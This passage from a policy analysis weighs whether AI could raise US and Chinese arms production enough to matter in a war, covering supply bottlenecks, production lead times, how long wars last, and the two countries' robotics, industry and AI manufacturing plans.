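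Several new companies now make solid rocket motors or plan to, but they may not increase output much if they depend on the same suppliers. The chief executive of L3Harris, one of the two established makers, said new competitors would have to wait behind his company for nozzles, igniters and cases. He has an interest in discouraging them, but Breaking Defense's *With the boom for solid rocket motors for missiles, a perilous crunch* (2026) reports waits of seven to ten months for certain nozzles and up to a year for propellants and other energetic parts. Only one American company makes ammonium perchlorate, which supplies the oxygen the fuel needs to burn.

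AI might help with inspection, which Rumbaugh and Karako count among the constraints. It could also suggest substitutes for scarce ingredients, but testing a substitute may take longer than finding it. A propellant has 10 to 12 carefully balanced ingredients. An executive at Nammo, a Norwegian rocket motor maker, said that changing even the aluminum powder means testing the propellant again, and possibly the motor and the whole missile.

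Ursa Major is trying to avoid some shortages by using fewer ingredients across its motors and replacing steel cases with composite ones. Engineers can make such changes without AI, though AI might help them compare more designs.

### Rare earth magnets

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. Some go into the very strong, light magnets that arms makers use in missile guidance, fighter radars and drone motors. China mines 69 percent of the world's supply, refines nearly 90 percent and makes over 90 percent of the magnets, according to CSIS. The United States led the world in rare earth mining until the mid-1990s, when cheaper Chinese supplies took over the market. From 2021 to 2024, 71 percent of US rare earth imports came from China.

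China has used this position in its trade dispute with the United States. In April 2025 it began requiring exporters to get a license for each sale of any of seven rare earths. In October it announced much broader controls, which it suspended a month later after President Trump met President Xi. On November 9, 2026, a day before the suspension ran out, China extended it by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It later also extended its suspension of separate restrictions on minerals such as gallium and germanium, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

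| Chinese controls | Coverage | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | In force |
| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, processing technology, and foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
| Separate mineral restrictions | Gallium, germanium and other materials bound for the United States | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |

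The suspension does not cover dysprosium and terbium, the metals that matter most for missiles. Both help a magnet keep its strength when hot. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that exporters still need a license for every sale.

The US government announced $7.6 billion in loans, grants and other support for rare earth projects between January 2025 and June 2026, compared with $1.8 billion in the previous five years. Some of this money may never arrive, because the total includes nonbinding letters of interest. The Pentagon also bought a $400 million stake in MP Materials, an American mining and magnet company, lent it $150 million and promised to buy its output. According to the White House, the loan helped the company raise another $1 billion privately. A separate $12 billion program, Project Vault, will stockpile 60 minerals.

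American production of rare earth compounds and metals rose from 95 tons in 2022 to 8,900 in 2025. That total doesn't show how much was dysprosium or terbium. A country also needs plants that turn the metals into magnets, and CSIS expects the rebuilding to take several more years. But arms makers use only a small share of the world's magnets, so a modest stockpile could protect missile production long before the United States can supply its carmakers.

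AI is more likely to find a substitute for rare-earth magnets than for anything else in short supply. In 2024 a British company, Materials Nexus, announced that its AI had helped design a magnet without rare earths in about three months. Arms makers would still need to know whether the magnet is strong enough for its size, works when hot and can survive years of storage. A weaker magnet might be good enough for a cheap drone, whose designer can fit a slightly heavier motor, but not for a missile with no spare room.

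### Microelectronics

The White House said in 2022 that each Javelin anti-tank missile contained more than 200 computer chips. A shortage of any one type can stop production. New chip plants take years to build. The Taiwanese company TSMC, for example, announced its first Arizona plant in 2020 and started volume production there in late 2024.

Weapons stay in production for decades, so some need chips that no one makes anymore. AI could help engineers redesign a circuit board around a chip they can buy, which would be much faster than building a chip plant. But they would have to test the new board, and it might still contain gallium, a metal used in many modern radars.

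### Dry docks and skilled workers

AI can help ships leave dry dock sooner, but it can't do the physical work of building more docks. The gain depends on how yards already use their docks. GAO's *Shipbuilding and Repair* (2025) found that some repair companies often had more capacity than the Navy used, yet might be unable to take an unplanned job because no dock of the right size was free. Better scheduling could help with that in peacetime. After a battle, many damaged ships could arrive at once, and the Navy has not worked out how much dock space it would need.

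Shipyards are also short of welders, electricians, pipefitters and machinists. A Navy-backed center in Danville, Virginia, offers 16-week courses in several manufacturing trades, though graduates still need experience before they can do the hardest work. If an AI tutor cut the courses to 12 weeks, each graduate would start work four weeks earlier, a one-time gain of about 8 percent of a year's work.

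Keeping workers may matter more. Navy officials said in 2025 that half or more of the new hires in some critical trades left within a year. If a yard that hires 1,000 people lost 40 percent of them instead of half, it would keep 600 rather than 500, or 20 percent more. Better pay or housing might achieve that without new technology. AI could help by letting less experienced people do more of the work, as simpler drawings did in aircraft plants in the 1940s. Welding robots could also replace some of the missing workers.

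### Qualification and safety tests

Before a plant can sell a new part to the armed forces, it usually has to prove that the part meets the specification and that the plant can make it consistently. Engineers may fire a rocket motor at very high and very low temperatures, shake it, drop it and store it under conditions that speed up aging. Helicon Chemical, a small Florida company that wants to become the second supplier of a binder for rocket propellant, expects that once it has the money, it will need 18 to 24 months to qualify its production and start supplying customers.

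Simulation can shorten the work before these tests. GAO found that digital engineering could speed up development of later versions of the Army's Precision Strike Missile. If a 24-month program includes six months of design analysis and AI halves the analysis time, the program takes 21 months. Saving much more time would require replacing physical tests with simulation, and officials would have to trust the simulation enough to allow that. Simulation is least reliable for new materials, because engineers have little data to check it against.

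Governments don't need AI to relax tests in wartime, but the tests catch real faults. For about three decades, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength tests on steel castings for submarine hulls. Automatic records would make such fraud harder to hide, as with welds, and might let inspectors approve good parts sooner.

### Limits set by the buyer

Some shortages exist because the government gave companies little reason to build more capacity. The White House's chapter on the arms industry cites the Pentagon's admission that it has made itself an unattractive customer through small orders, long gaps between them and needlessly customized designs. Companies also face what economists call the hold-up problem, the risk that after they build a special plant, their only buyer will want a lower price or change its mind.

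Small suppliers are the most exposed to funding delays. In January 2026, Helicon was waiting for a $15 million Pentagon contract that budget disputes had delayed, which pushed back the second source of the binder by the same length of time. GAO found a similar problem in shipbuilding, where year-to-year changes in the Navy's plans discourage yards from investing.

Buyers also create single suppliers. If the government orders only enough of a part to keep one plant busy, a second plant looks wasteful, but production stops if the only plant is destroyed. AI can identify such risks, though someone still has to pay for a second plant. Govini, a software company, says it had used its data to flag the Tennessee explosives supplier as a risk before the 2025 explosion, but it has an interest in saying so because it sells the software.

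Ordinary investment can raise output a great deal. After L3Harris paid for new tooling at a motor-case supplier, the supplier's monthly output rose by 1,000 percent. Similar spending at a nozzle supplier raised capacity by 350 percent. These are the company's own figures, and the case maker may have started from a very low level. Still, both increases are far larger than any gain studies have found from AI in an existing factory.

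Longer contracts give companies a reason to make such investments. Northrop Grumman, the other established motor maker, argues that it could expand substantially if the government made longer purchase commitments, according to SpaceNews' *Northrop Grumman says industry ready to scale solid rocket production*. Northrop has a commercial interest in saying this, but companies have also started spending their own money. L3Harris has pledged more than $1 billion to expand a site in Virginia under the Pentagon's new framework agreements. The missile startup Castelion is paying for a larger factory because the Pentagon plans to buy about 12,000 of its missiles over five years. These cases show that large, steady orders bring investment in capacity, though it is too early to know how many more missiles will result.

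### What happens after a bottleneck clears

Supporters of AI in production can reply that bottlenecks are not permanent. If AI lets a missile maker assemble the same number of missiles with fewer people, the company can spend the savings on more motors and, once motors are no longer scarce, on seekers. AI might therefore add many missiles over five years even if it adds none this year.

This works best when workers and equipment can move to the next problem. Anduril noticed that one of its nozzle suppliers owned machines that could also wind motor cases. It taught the supplier to make the cases and has since fired motors that use them. AI that searches suppliers' records could find more such matches. However, an assembly worker can't easily become a propellant chemist, and an explosives plant may take years to build after it is funded.

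The reply is also stronger if AI improves many steps at once. In the missile example, 20 percent more motors, seekers and warheads would give 20 percent more missiles, whichever part was scarcest. Software for scheduling, inspection and maintenance could reach suppliers of all these parts, but many small ones have neither the money nor the records to use it. If the only American maker of ammonium perchlorate was already at full capacity, rocket motor output would soon stop rising even if every other supplier improved.

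## Short wars, long wars and the time a surge takes

Clearing one bottleneck after another takes years, and a war may be over by then. The argument's fourth premise, that AI's gains in production arrive before the war is decided, can therefore be false even if every plant improves as much as its owner hopes.

### The wait for new weapons

CSIS gives lead times of 25 to 51 months for critical American munitions, but these leave out the time it takes to sign a contract and to complete an order after the first delivery. In *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* (2026), Cancian and Park break down the full wait for the JASSM, an air-launched cruise missile. They expect the Pentagon to sign the contract for its 2027 order six months into the fiscal year. The first missile should arrive 36 months later and the last one 11 months after that, or 53 months after the fiscal year begins.

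If AI doubled the speed of final deliveries, the last JASSM would arrive about five months sooner, which is only 10 percent of the wait. To save much more time, AI would have to shorten the 36 months before the first delivery, when the order may be waiting behind earlier ones.

Cancian and Park also estimate when the United States will have replaced the missiles it fired at Iran in early 2026:

| Missile | Return to prewar stock |
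|---|---|
| JASSM and Precision Strike Missile | several months to a year |
| SM-3 and SM-6 naval interceptors | early 2029 |
| THAAD interceptor | end of 2029 |
| Patriot interceptor | mid-2029 or later |
| Tomahawk cruise missile | late 2030 |

American forces fired more than 1,000 JASSMs and more than 1,000 Tomahawks. The Air Force had ordered almost 500 JASSMs a year for a decade, but the services had bought an average of only 86 Tomahawks a year. The weapons a state receives in the first three years of a war therefore depend mostly on its earlier orders. Congress has since become willing to pay for far more missiles, and Cancian and Park conclude that the problem is now time rather than money.

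Ships take much longer to replace. In their 2020 study, Cancian and colleagues calculated that replacing the US Navy's submarines at surge rates would take about 20 years, and replacing its cruisers and destroyers about 40. In the same study, going from one shift a day to three cut the average replacement time for major weapon programs by only 39 percent, rather than the two-thirds expected from tripling output, because plants ran into limits on space and tools. That average covers 38 of 87 major programs, since the rest were ships or lacked usable data.

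In wartime a state needs to replace its losses, which may be smaller than its whole inventory but come much faster. Cancian and colleagues suppose that an intense war destroys 1 percent of the American tank force every day. The Army's 15 armored brigades would lose 390 tanks in the first month, while the factory, at its surge rate, would build 29. Tanks from training units and repair shops could fill the gap for about two months. By the tenth month, the force would have only 158 of its about 1,300 tanks left. If AI tripled production to 87 a month from the first day, new tanks would still cover less than a quarter of the early losses.

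The 1 percent rate comes from a few past campaigns, including the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, which lasted 20 days. Armies that run short of tanks usually attack less often, so losses would probably slow and the war might last longer, which would give the factories more time.

### An example of two rivals

Suppose two states each start a war with 3,000 weapons and make 600 a year, and neither loses any. State A begins expanding its plants on the first day, and its output triples after 30 months, while State B never expands its plants.

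| Month | State A | State B | A's lead in numbers | Quality edge this offsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 3,000 | none | none |
| 30 | 4,500 | 4,500 | none | none |
| 36 | 5,400 | 4,800 | 1.13 to 1 | 1.27 to 1 |
| 48 | 7,200 | 5,400 | 1.33 to 1 | 1.78 to 1 |
| 60 | 9,000 | 6,000 | 1.5 to 1 | 2.25 to 1 |

The last column squares the lead in numbers, as Lanchester's square law requires.

Now suppose State B installs a software update in the first month that immediately makes its weapons 25 percent better. Under the square law, the update is worth about 12 percent more weapons (√1.25 ≈ 1.12). B is stronger until A catches up in month 36. By month 60, A's force is 1.8 times as strong as B's.

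The example makes optimistic assumptions for both sides. A software advantage may not last three years, because the enemy can find a decoy or copy the idea. AI alone has never tripled a factory's output. A 15 percent increase is near the top of the range for existing plants. If AI raised A's output by that much from the first day, A would have 6,450 weapons at month 60 and B would have 6,000. That lead would offset a quality advantage of only 16 percent, so B would still be ahead after five years if its update kept its value.

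AI might help A more by speeding up the expansion, for instance by helping engineers plan a plant and find faults in new machines. If output tripled after 12 months instead of 30, A would overtake B's software in month 17.

Losses also make production matter more, because they use up the weapons each side had at the start. If both sides lost 5 percent of their weapons every month, each would be down to about 1,430 by month 30. By month 60, A would have 2.4 times as many as B, compared with 1.5 times without losses.

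On these numbers, AI weapons matter more than AI in production in any war that ends within a year. AI in production can matter more in a war of three years or longer, or in a shorter one if production expands quickly, but only if it brings a much larger gain than existing plants have achieved so far.

### Weapons that arrive sooner

A 30-month delay is realistic for a complex missile but too long for a simple one. According to CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* (2026), the Pentagon signed agreements for cheap ground-launched cruise missiles in May 2026 and expects the first 1,000 from Anduril in 2027. A Tomahawk order, by contrast, takes 34 months from contract to first delivery.

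In *Out of Ammo*, a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations report, Doshi and colleagues asked which weapons the United States could build in large numbers within two years. They ruled out relying on submarines, fighters and the most advanced missiles, whatever reforms the Pentagon makes, but thought the country could greatly increase production of attack drones, cheap cruise missiles and simple sensors. AI seems most useful in producing cheap missiles and drones, so the easiest gains from it would also come soonest.

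So far, these are mostly plans. Doshi and colleagues found that the Pentagon had spent less than 10 percent of the money that a 2025 law provided for such weapons.

### How long a war over Taiwan might last

Much American planning for a great-power war concerns a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which CSIS has studied in a series of war games. According to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Will Run Out of Anti-Ship Missiles in a Fight with China*, American players used up their Long Range Anti-Ship Missiles within a week in every game. Over three weeks they fired an average of about 450 of them, along with 4,000 JASSMs and 400 Tomahawks. CSIS slides on a war in 2028, published by the House China Select Committee, show all 440 anti-ship missiles running out in three to seven days. Taiwan's own anti-ship missiles also lasted about a week, according to CSIS's *Is the United States Prepared for a War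 with China?* (2026).

Replacing 440 missiles a week would require making almost 23,000 a year. No likely improvement in production would come close to that rate, so in the first weeks each side would fight with what it had already built.

The games stop after three or four weeks, so they provide little evidence about when the war would end. According to the slides, players change tactics as long-range missiles run out, which suggests that a shortage would not necessarily stop the fighting. Even in the most optimistic outcome for the United States and its allies, they lose 290 combat aircraft and 24 ships in four weeks, according to CSIS's *Strengthening Surge Capacity* (2026). At the recent rate of about 156 F-35s a year, building 290 fighters would take almost two years.

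Such a war could be short. An invasion fleet has to land troops and keep them supplied, and the invasion fails if the fleet loses too many ships. Freymann and Halem think a heavy enough defeat in the first days or weeks might lead one side to give up.

But they also warn that China might prolong the war on purpose, since the United States would have to supply its forces across the Pacific. Instead of invading, China could impose a blockade, which can last for months without a decisive battle. CNAS's *Deterrence at Scale* (2026) lists long wars, from the Punic Wars to the Second World War, in which industrial capacity tipped the result. Those examples show why output matters once a war is long, but not how often wars become long.

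Experts have a poor record of predicting how long wars will last. Brookings' *Do low munitions inventories invite aggression?* points out that early estimates of the length and casualties of recent American wars were often wrong by 100 percent or more. In February 2022 Russian planners expected to take Kyiv within days, and many Western officials feared they would. By December 2026 the war in Ukraine had lasted more than four years and nine months.

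The war in Ukraine has lasted long enough for even slow expansions of production to matter. American shell production took about three years to rise from 14,000 to 40,000 a month, and Ukraine greatly increased its drone output in the third and fourth years of the war. A planner who expected a short war in 2022 would have seen no point in starting either expansion.

Wars can also stop and start again. The main American bombing campaign against Iran lasted 39 days, but the conflict was still unsettled in November 2026, when *Munition Inventories* (Park, 2026) reported that President Trump was considering resuming it. A pause of several months gives both sides' factories time to refill stocks.

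### Building up before a war

A state can avoid much of the delay by expanding before the war. If State A had already tripled its output when the fighting began, it would have a third more weapons than State B after one year instead of after four. Cancian and colleagues credit the success of American mobilization in the Second World War to its having started years before the United States entered the war. Even so, planners had expected mobilization to take 18 months but found that many items needed two to three years, according to CSBA.

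CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* explains that spare capacity is expensive to keep and that the Pentagon treated it as waste for decades. Companies still hesitate to build it because their contracts may end when the current conflicts do, Cancian said in Federal News Network's *Closing the missile gap in munitions manufacturing* (2026). According to John's *The Iran war drained U.S. missile stocks needed to deter China* (2026), a November 2026 GAO report found that the Pentagon had no overall plan linking munitions production and funding to its total needs, and no office in charge of one.

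A cheaper option is to sign up civilian manufacturers in advance. In *Arsenal in Transition*, Wanek assesses a proposed reserve of commercial firms that would switch to arms production in a crisis. AI could make this more practical if it can quickly reprogram the firms' machines for military parts. The firms would still need practice runs in peacetime to prove that the parts work.

A visible build-up might prevent the war. The Defense Science Board argues that demonstrating the country's full industrial capacity will be key to deterring major conflict. The deterrent effect depends on what the rival is planning. A government that hopes to seize an island in a month has little reason to fear missiles due in the third year, unless it doubts that it can win so quickly.

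A production surge might also provoke an early attack. When a state announces that it will triple missile production by 2030, its rival learns roughly when its own chances in a war will get worse. In July 1940 Congress approved an expansion of the US Navy by about 70 percent. Japanese naval leaders expected their relative strength to fall every year after that. This expectation and the American oil embargo were among the reasons Japan attacked in December 1941.

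Cancian and Park see a similar "window of vulnerability" in the Pacific until American missile stocks recover. They say China's lack of recent combat experience may make it cautious in the meantime, and Brookings calls an attack based on low American stocks a huge and probably foolish gamble. Any tool that shortened the expansion would also shorten this window. Better targeting software is easier to hide than a new factory, so it gives a rival less reason to strike first, but it can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it.

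The rival may also build more. Before the First World War, Britain responded to Germany's new battleships by building more of its own, and Germany never caught up. If State B tripled its output at the same time as State A, each would have 9,000 weapons at month 60, and neither would have gained an advantage from the extra spending.

### The limit set by nuclear weapons

The United States, China and Russia all have nuclear weapons, so none of them can expect to defeat another as completely as the Allies defeated Germany. *US-Japan-Taiwan Dialogue*, the record of a 2023 meeting organized by the American think tank FPRI, raises the possibility that the United States and China could both sustain a long conventional war. Either might then be tempted to use nuclear weapons against military targets to break the stalemate. If so, a growing lead in arms production could become dangerous to the side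 that has it, because an enemy facing certain defeat has less to lose by using nuclear weapons.

The main reply is that nuclear powers have still needed conventional strength. In the 1950s the United States relied on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation to make up for the Soviet Union's larger forces in Europe. From the late 1970s it invested heavily in stealth and precision weapons instead. In its study of a war with China, CSIS credits the combination of these weapons and new tactics with deterring the Soviet Union. It quotes the Soviet defense minister telling his allies that the military balance was not in their favor.

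Russia has also accepted serious defeats in Ukraine, including its retreat from the city of Kherson in 2022, without using nuclear weapons, but Ukraine has none. The few direct wars between nuclear-armed states are a closer comparison for a war between the United States and China, and they have been short and limited. India and Pakistan fought for less than three months in 1999 and for four days in 2025. These cases are too few to rule out a long US-China war, but they make one seem less likely than the world wars would suggest.

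Nuclear weapons therefore reduce the value of a very large lead in arms output more than they reduce the value of producing enough. A state that runs out of conventional missiles may have to choose between giving in and threatening nuclear war, and new production can postpone that choice. Once a state has what it needs to stop an invasion or keep a sea route open, extra output is less useful, because the final victory it might make possible is too dangerous to pursue. The same limit applies to AI weapons, but they would often have their effect in the first weeks, well before either side faced defeat in a long war.

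### Attacks on plants and supply lines

Destroying a factory gains an enemy more in a longer war, because the factory would have had time to make more weapons. American forces struck Iran's arms plants in 2026 as well as its missiles and bases. In the earlier example, an attack that delayed State A's expansion by a year would leave it with 7,800 weapons at month 60 instead of 9,000.

An enemy can also attack AI-reliant plants through their software. In 2025 a cyberattack stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover's British car plants for about five weeks. Cancian and colleagues warn that civilian manufacturers often have weaker cyber defenses than arms makers, which would matter if they switched to making weapons.

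An enemy can do similar damage by cutting off parts. The F-35 has about 300,000 different parts, of which Turkish companies made roughly 1,000. After the United States expelled Turkey from the program, replacing those parts took years, even though it was peacetime and the other suppliers were still working. A war in the Pacific would probably disrupt supplies from allied and neutral countries as well as from China.

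Finished weapons then have to reach the front. Freymann and Halem point out that American forces in the western Pacific depend on a few large ports and airfields, and that the average ship in the Ready Reserve Force, a government fleet for moving military cargo, is over 45 years old. The Heritage Foundation's *Assessing the U.S. Indo-Pacific Munitions System* (2026) adds that American munitions are concentrated in a few large hubs that Chinese missiles could hit.

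The danger of nuclear escalation may protect some factories, since bombing a nuclear power's homeland is much riskier than bombing Iran. Governments can also spread production out. Ukraine's drone makers work at many small sites, so one Russian missile rarely stops much of their output. The United States can't easily do the same for its most demanding weapons, because it has only two yards that build nuclear submarines and one plant that makes the explosive RDX.

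## Whether China or the United States would gain more

Even if AI raises arms production in time to affect a war, it shifts the military balance only if one side gains more than its rival. A state can gain more in percentage terms and still gain fewer weapons if it produces less to begin with.

Suppose State A makes 1,000 missiles a year and State B makes 200. AI raises A's output by 20 percent and B's by 50 percent. A gets 200 extra missiles and B gets 100, so A's lead grows from 800 missiles to 900. But A now makes only four times as many as B, down from five. Under Lanchester's square law, B's weapons would have to be 16 times as effective as A's to offset A's numbers, down from 25 times.

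Whether B is better off depends on the kind of fighting. If the two forces shoot at each other, the ratio between them matters most, and B has gained. If A attacks with missiles and each of B's interceptors stops one, 900 missiles now get through instead of 800. Any gain above 20 percent improves the ratio for B, but B would have to more than double its output to reduce the difference in numbers.

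China's lead over the United States in weapons production ranges from slight in fighters to enormous in small drones, so the ratio is not five to one for every weapon. Chinese manufacturing as a whole produces roughly 1.6 times as much value as American manufacturing.

### Which armed forces gained from electricity

Ding and Dafoe offer the most developed theory of who gains militarily from a technology like AI. They argue that a general-purpose technology brings its full benefits only when other technologies change to fit it. They expect its effects on armed forces to take decades and to come from many modest applications rather than one decisive weapon. Some of those effects would come through higher industrial productivity.

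They also predict, in what they call the industrial dependency hypothesis, that armed forces gain most when they can draw on a strong civilian industry in the technology. Civilian firms make most of the improvements to a general-purpose technology and train most of the people who understand it. A government can set up a special laboratory to build one weapon, but it can't staff work on hundreds of small applications that way.

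Their test case is electricity, mostly from the late nineteenth century to the end of the First World War. It gave armed forces searchlights, electric firing of guns, telephones and radio, but not the electric rays that some observers expected to destroy whole armies. The new equipment spread slowly. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to adopt it fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Electricity also helped factories make more arms. Britain had 154 airplanes in August 1914, and four years later its plants were building 30,000 a year.

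Russia's army paid for electrical research, trained scientists and bought more electricity than anyone else in the country. Its electric mines were good enough that Japan sent a delegation to study them in 1877. But Russia had no leading electrical company, and the First World War cut off imports of transformers and measuring instruments. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones and a few Morse machines. The Germans learned its marching orders from its radio messages and took 100,000 Russian prisoners. Britain had a much stronger electrical industry, and its radio intelligence broke German ciphers and tracked German ships.

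Ding and Dafoe conclude that Russia probably did not fall behind in electricity simply because it was poorer or its officers disliked new technology. They looked at submarines, which had few civilian uses. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and the best of them matched foreign designs, although its civilian shipyards were weak.

Scale may explain the difference between the two cases, because an army of millions needs far more telephone operators than 18 submarines need specialists. Any technology that Russia had to use on a large scale might have exposed its shortage of skilled people, whether or not it was general-purpose. The choice of countries also favors the theory. Comparing Germany with Britain would support it less, because Germany had the larger electrical industry and still lost the contest in naval radio intelligence.

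More importantly for the question of arms output, the British advantage that Ding and Dafoe document is in communications. They argue that electricity raised arms production, but they don't show that British arms plants gained more from it than Russian ones did.

AI software may also spread faster than electricity did. Ding and Dafoe estimate that if AI followed electricity's timetable, starting from the machine learning advances of the early 2010s, its main military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. They acknowledge that adoption may be getting faster.

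The theory also doesn't establish which country would gain more. The United States has a strong base in AI if that means companies that build models and chips, but China may have one if it means factories and engineers who can use AI on a production line. Ding has since argued that spreading a general-purpose technology through the economy matters more than inventing it, and EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy*, a podcast from an American think tank, reports that he sees big American advantages over China in doing so. But that judgment covers whole economies, including offices, banks and hospitals. Factories matter most for arms production, and American factories were slow to adopt AI in the 2021 census survey.

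### The argument that AI narrows the gap

*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz 2018) argued that AI could spread quickly and leave its inventors with little lasting advantage. If private companies keep leading AI development and military uses stay close to civilian ones, many countries can adopt the same methods, much as they did with steel and chemicals in the late nineteenth century. That could narrow the gap between the United States and China, and between other states.

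Drezner (2019), in *Technological change and international relations*, reached a similar view by comparing general-purpose technologies with prestige projects such as space programs. The enormous fixed costs of government-run prestige projects keep most states out. Private firms develop general-purpose technologies, which have lower entry costs, so states that start behind can catch up.

Rivalry may speed up adoption. *Technological change and the international system*, which covers the past two hundred years, found that countries adopt new technology faster when power is less concentrated in a few states, because they fear falling behind. A state that sees its rival's factories improving has a strong reason to copy the improvements.

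Horowitz also wrote that early leaders would instead keep their advantage if the most important military uses come from secret defense research, or if computing becomes so expensive that only the richest states can afford the best AI. He added that inventing a technology doesn't guarantee using it well. Britain built the first aircraft carrier in 1918 but thought of its aircraft mainly as spotters for battleships, and the American and Japanese navies overtook it.

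Ding and Dafoe reply that buying one dynamo did not electrify an army. Similarly, a Chinese and an American shipyard could run the same scheduling software and get very different results, depending on whether their records are accurate and their managers act on the schedule.

Even if AI spreads quickly to both countries, as the leveling argument holds, their arms output would not necessarily become more equal. If plants in both countries increase output by 20 percent, the ratio stays the same, and the larger producer's lead in numbers grows by 20 percent. Rapid spread would therefore help preserve China's lead in the weapons it already builds in larger numbers.

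### Robots

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, publishes the best comparable figures on factory automation. China accounted for 59 percent of the robots installed in 2025, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, released in September 2026. The robot density figures here come from Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur*, a Spanish trade report on IFR data from November.

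| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Robots per 10,000 factory workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | up 20% | 193 |
| United States | almost 38,500 | up 12% | 323 |
| Japan | 36,219 | down 19% | 452 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | down 1% | 1,066 |

China installed about nine times as many robots as the United States. It also has more than 100 million factory workers, compared with under 13 million, so the two countries installed about the same number per worker, roughly 30 for every 10,000. (Older articles give China 470 robots per 10,000 workers, which would put it ahead of the United States. That figure assumed a much smaller workforce than China's economic census has since counted.)

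Many new American robots only replace old ones. According to Control Design's *US lags behind China in factory robot deployment* (2025), American factories installed 34,200 robots in 2024, but the number in use rose by only about 11,500, or 3 percent, to 393,700. Around two-thirds of the new robots therefore replaced retired ones. China had 2,027,000 robots in use that year, according to China Daily (2025). Its robot density rose by about 115 robots per 10,000 workers between 2020 and 2025, compared with about 41 in North America.

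Most of these robots make cars, electronics and other civilian goods. The metal and machinery industry, whose plants cut and weld steel, is probably the most relevant to arms production. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that this industry installed 78,700 robots in China in 2025, up 44 percent and twice as many as all American industries combined.

### Machine tools, engineers and power

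China makes roughly a third of the world's machine tools by value, several times the American share. It still imports many of the most precise machines and electronic controllers, which are important for making engine blades and submarine parts, mainly from Japan and Germany. The United States depends on many of the same suppliers, but they are based in allied countries.

Chinese universities award well over a million first degrees in engineering a year, compared with well under 200,000 at American universities. The quality of the degrees varies, and few of these graduates go to work in arms plants. But Ding and Dafoe stress that a broad supply of competent AI engineers matters more than a few star researchers, so the number of graduates is more important here than it would be in a contest to build the best model.

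China also generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, about 10,000 terawatt-hours in 2024 compared with 4,400, and adds new capacity much faster. Electricity supply could limit a country that wants to expand steelmaking, chemical plants and AI data centers at once, though it is unlikely to limit an arms plant that installs scheduling software.

China's civilian and military industries are also closely connected. The state group that builds its warships earns most of its revenue from civilian work, so it can test an automated welding line on cargo ships and then move the method to a naval yard. Most large American arms makers have no comparable civilian business, and the United States has few commercial shipyards to learn from. But newer American firms such as Palantir and Anduril bring in software from outside the traditional arms industry.

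### China's plan for AI in factories

The Chinese government adopted a policy for AI in manufacturing in December 2025, and CSET published an English translation, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* (2026). CSET notes that the policy emphasizes agents, AI systems that carry out tasks as well as producing text, and that its appendices are unusually specific about how industries such as aerospace, new materials and semiconductors should use large AI models.

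China's government wants factories to make deep use of three to five general-purpose models by 2027, according to the Hunan Provincial Government. Beijing also wants 1,000 advanced industrial agents, 100 high-quality datasets and 500 typical applications. Provinces have added their own targets. Jiangsu Provincial Government's *Jiangsu Issues Implementation Plan for “Artificial Intelligence + Manufacturing”* (2026) commits the province to a diagnostic review of every larger industrial firm by 2027 and to about 100 agents.

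None of these targets measures output. A firm can complete its review and change nothing, and an official who has to report 100 agents has a reason to count weak ones. The published results don't measure output either. CGTN (2026), a state broadcaster, reported that industrial agents covered more than 70 percent of business activities at the country's top-ranked smart factories. The government picks these factories because they are advanced, and "covered" could mean anything from running a machine to drafting an email.

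China's new five-year plan directs AI research toward physical uses such as robots, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). The plan is evidence of China's priorities. China's earlier push to install robots did result in very large numbers of them, but it is unknown whether the push for AI will produce more goods per worker.

### Corruption in China's arms industry

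China's arms makers have corruption problems that better factories won't fix. In June 2024 the Communist Party expelled Li Shangfu, a former defense minister who had earlier run weapons procurement, for taking and paying bribes. Investigators have also removed many generals and heads of state arms companies.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in December 2025 that the arms revenue of China's largest producers fell by 10 percent in 2024, while revenue rose for producers in most other countries. It blamed the decline on corruption cases that delayed or canceled contracts. Revenue at Norinco, the main maker of weapons for the army, fell by 31 percent. Revenue can fall without an equal fall in output, and warships still arrived on schedule, but a drop of that size is larger than most estimates of what AI adds to a factory's output over several years.

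Corruption can also result in weapons that don't work. Bloomberg reported in January 2024 that American intelligence had found Chinese missiles filled with water instead of fuel. The claim could be true only of liquid-fueled missiles, which are a minority of China's missiles, and no one has confirmed it publicly. Automated inspection could make such fraud harder, but software trained on false test results will learn to approve bad parts.

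### Models, chips and export controls

American companies build the strongest AI models, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. The United States also has far more computing power for AI, partly because of its export controls. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines used to make them, although successive administrations have loosened some rules and tightened others.

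The controls probably do little to slow factories' current uses of AI. A camera system that looks for cracks can run on a cheap chip beside the machine, and running a scheduling program takes much less computing power than training a large model. Weapons mostly use older types of chip that China can make itself.

The controls would matter more if factories came to depend on large numbers of agents to design parts, program machines and control robots all day. China would then have to divide scarce computing power among its factories, armed forces and AI laboratories. The manufacturing policy is meant to prevent this. China Daily's *China sets 2027 goal for breakthrough in core AI tech* reports that the policy supports Chinese chips for training models and smaller chips for running them on site. In the long run, the controls may therefore push China to build its chip industry faster than it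 otherwise would have.

### What Japan and South Korea add

The United States would look much stronger with its allies' factories included. South Korea and Japan together built around 40 percent of the world's commercial shipping tonnage in 2024, when the American share was 0.11 percent. The three countries together installed about 105,000 robots in 2025, so counting the allies reduces China's lead in installations from nine to one to a little over three to one. Japanese companies also make many of the robots and machine tools in other countries' factories, including China's. Foreign suppliers provided 159,000 of the robots China installed in 2025, though they built many of these in China.

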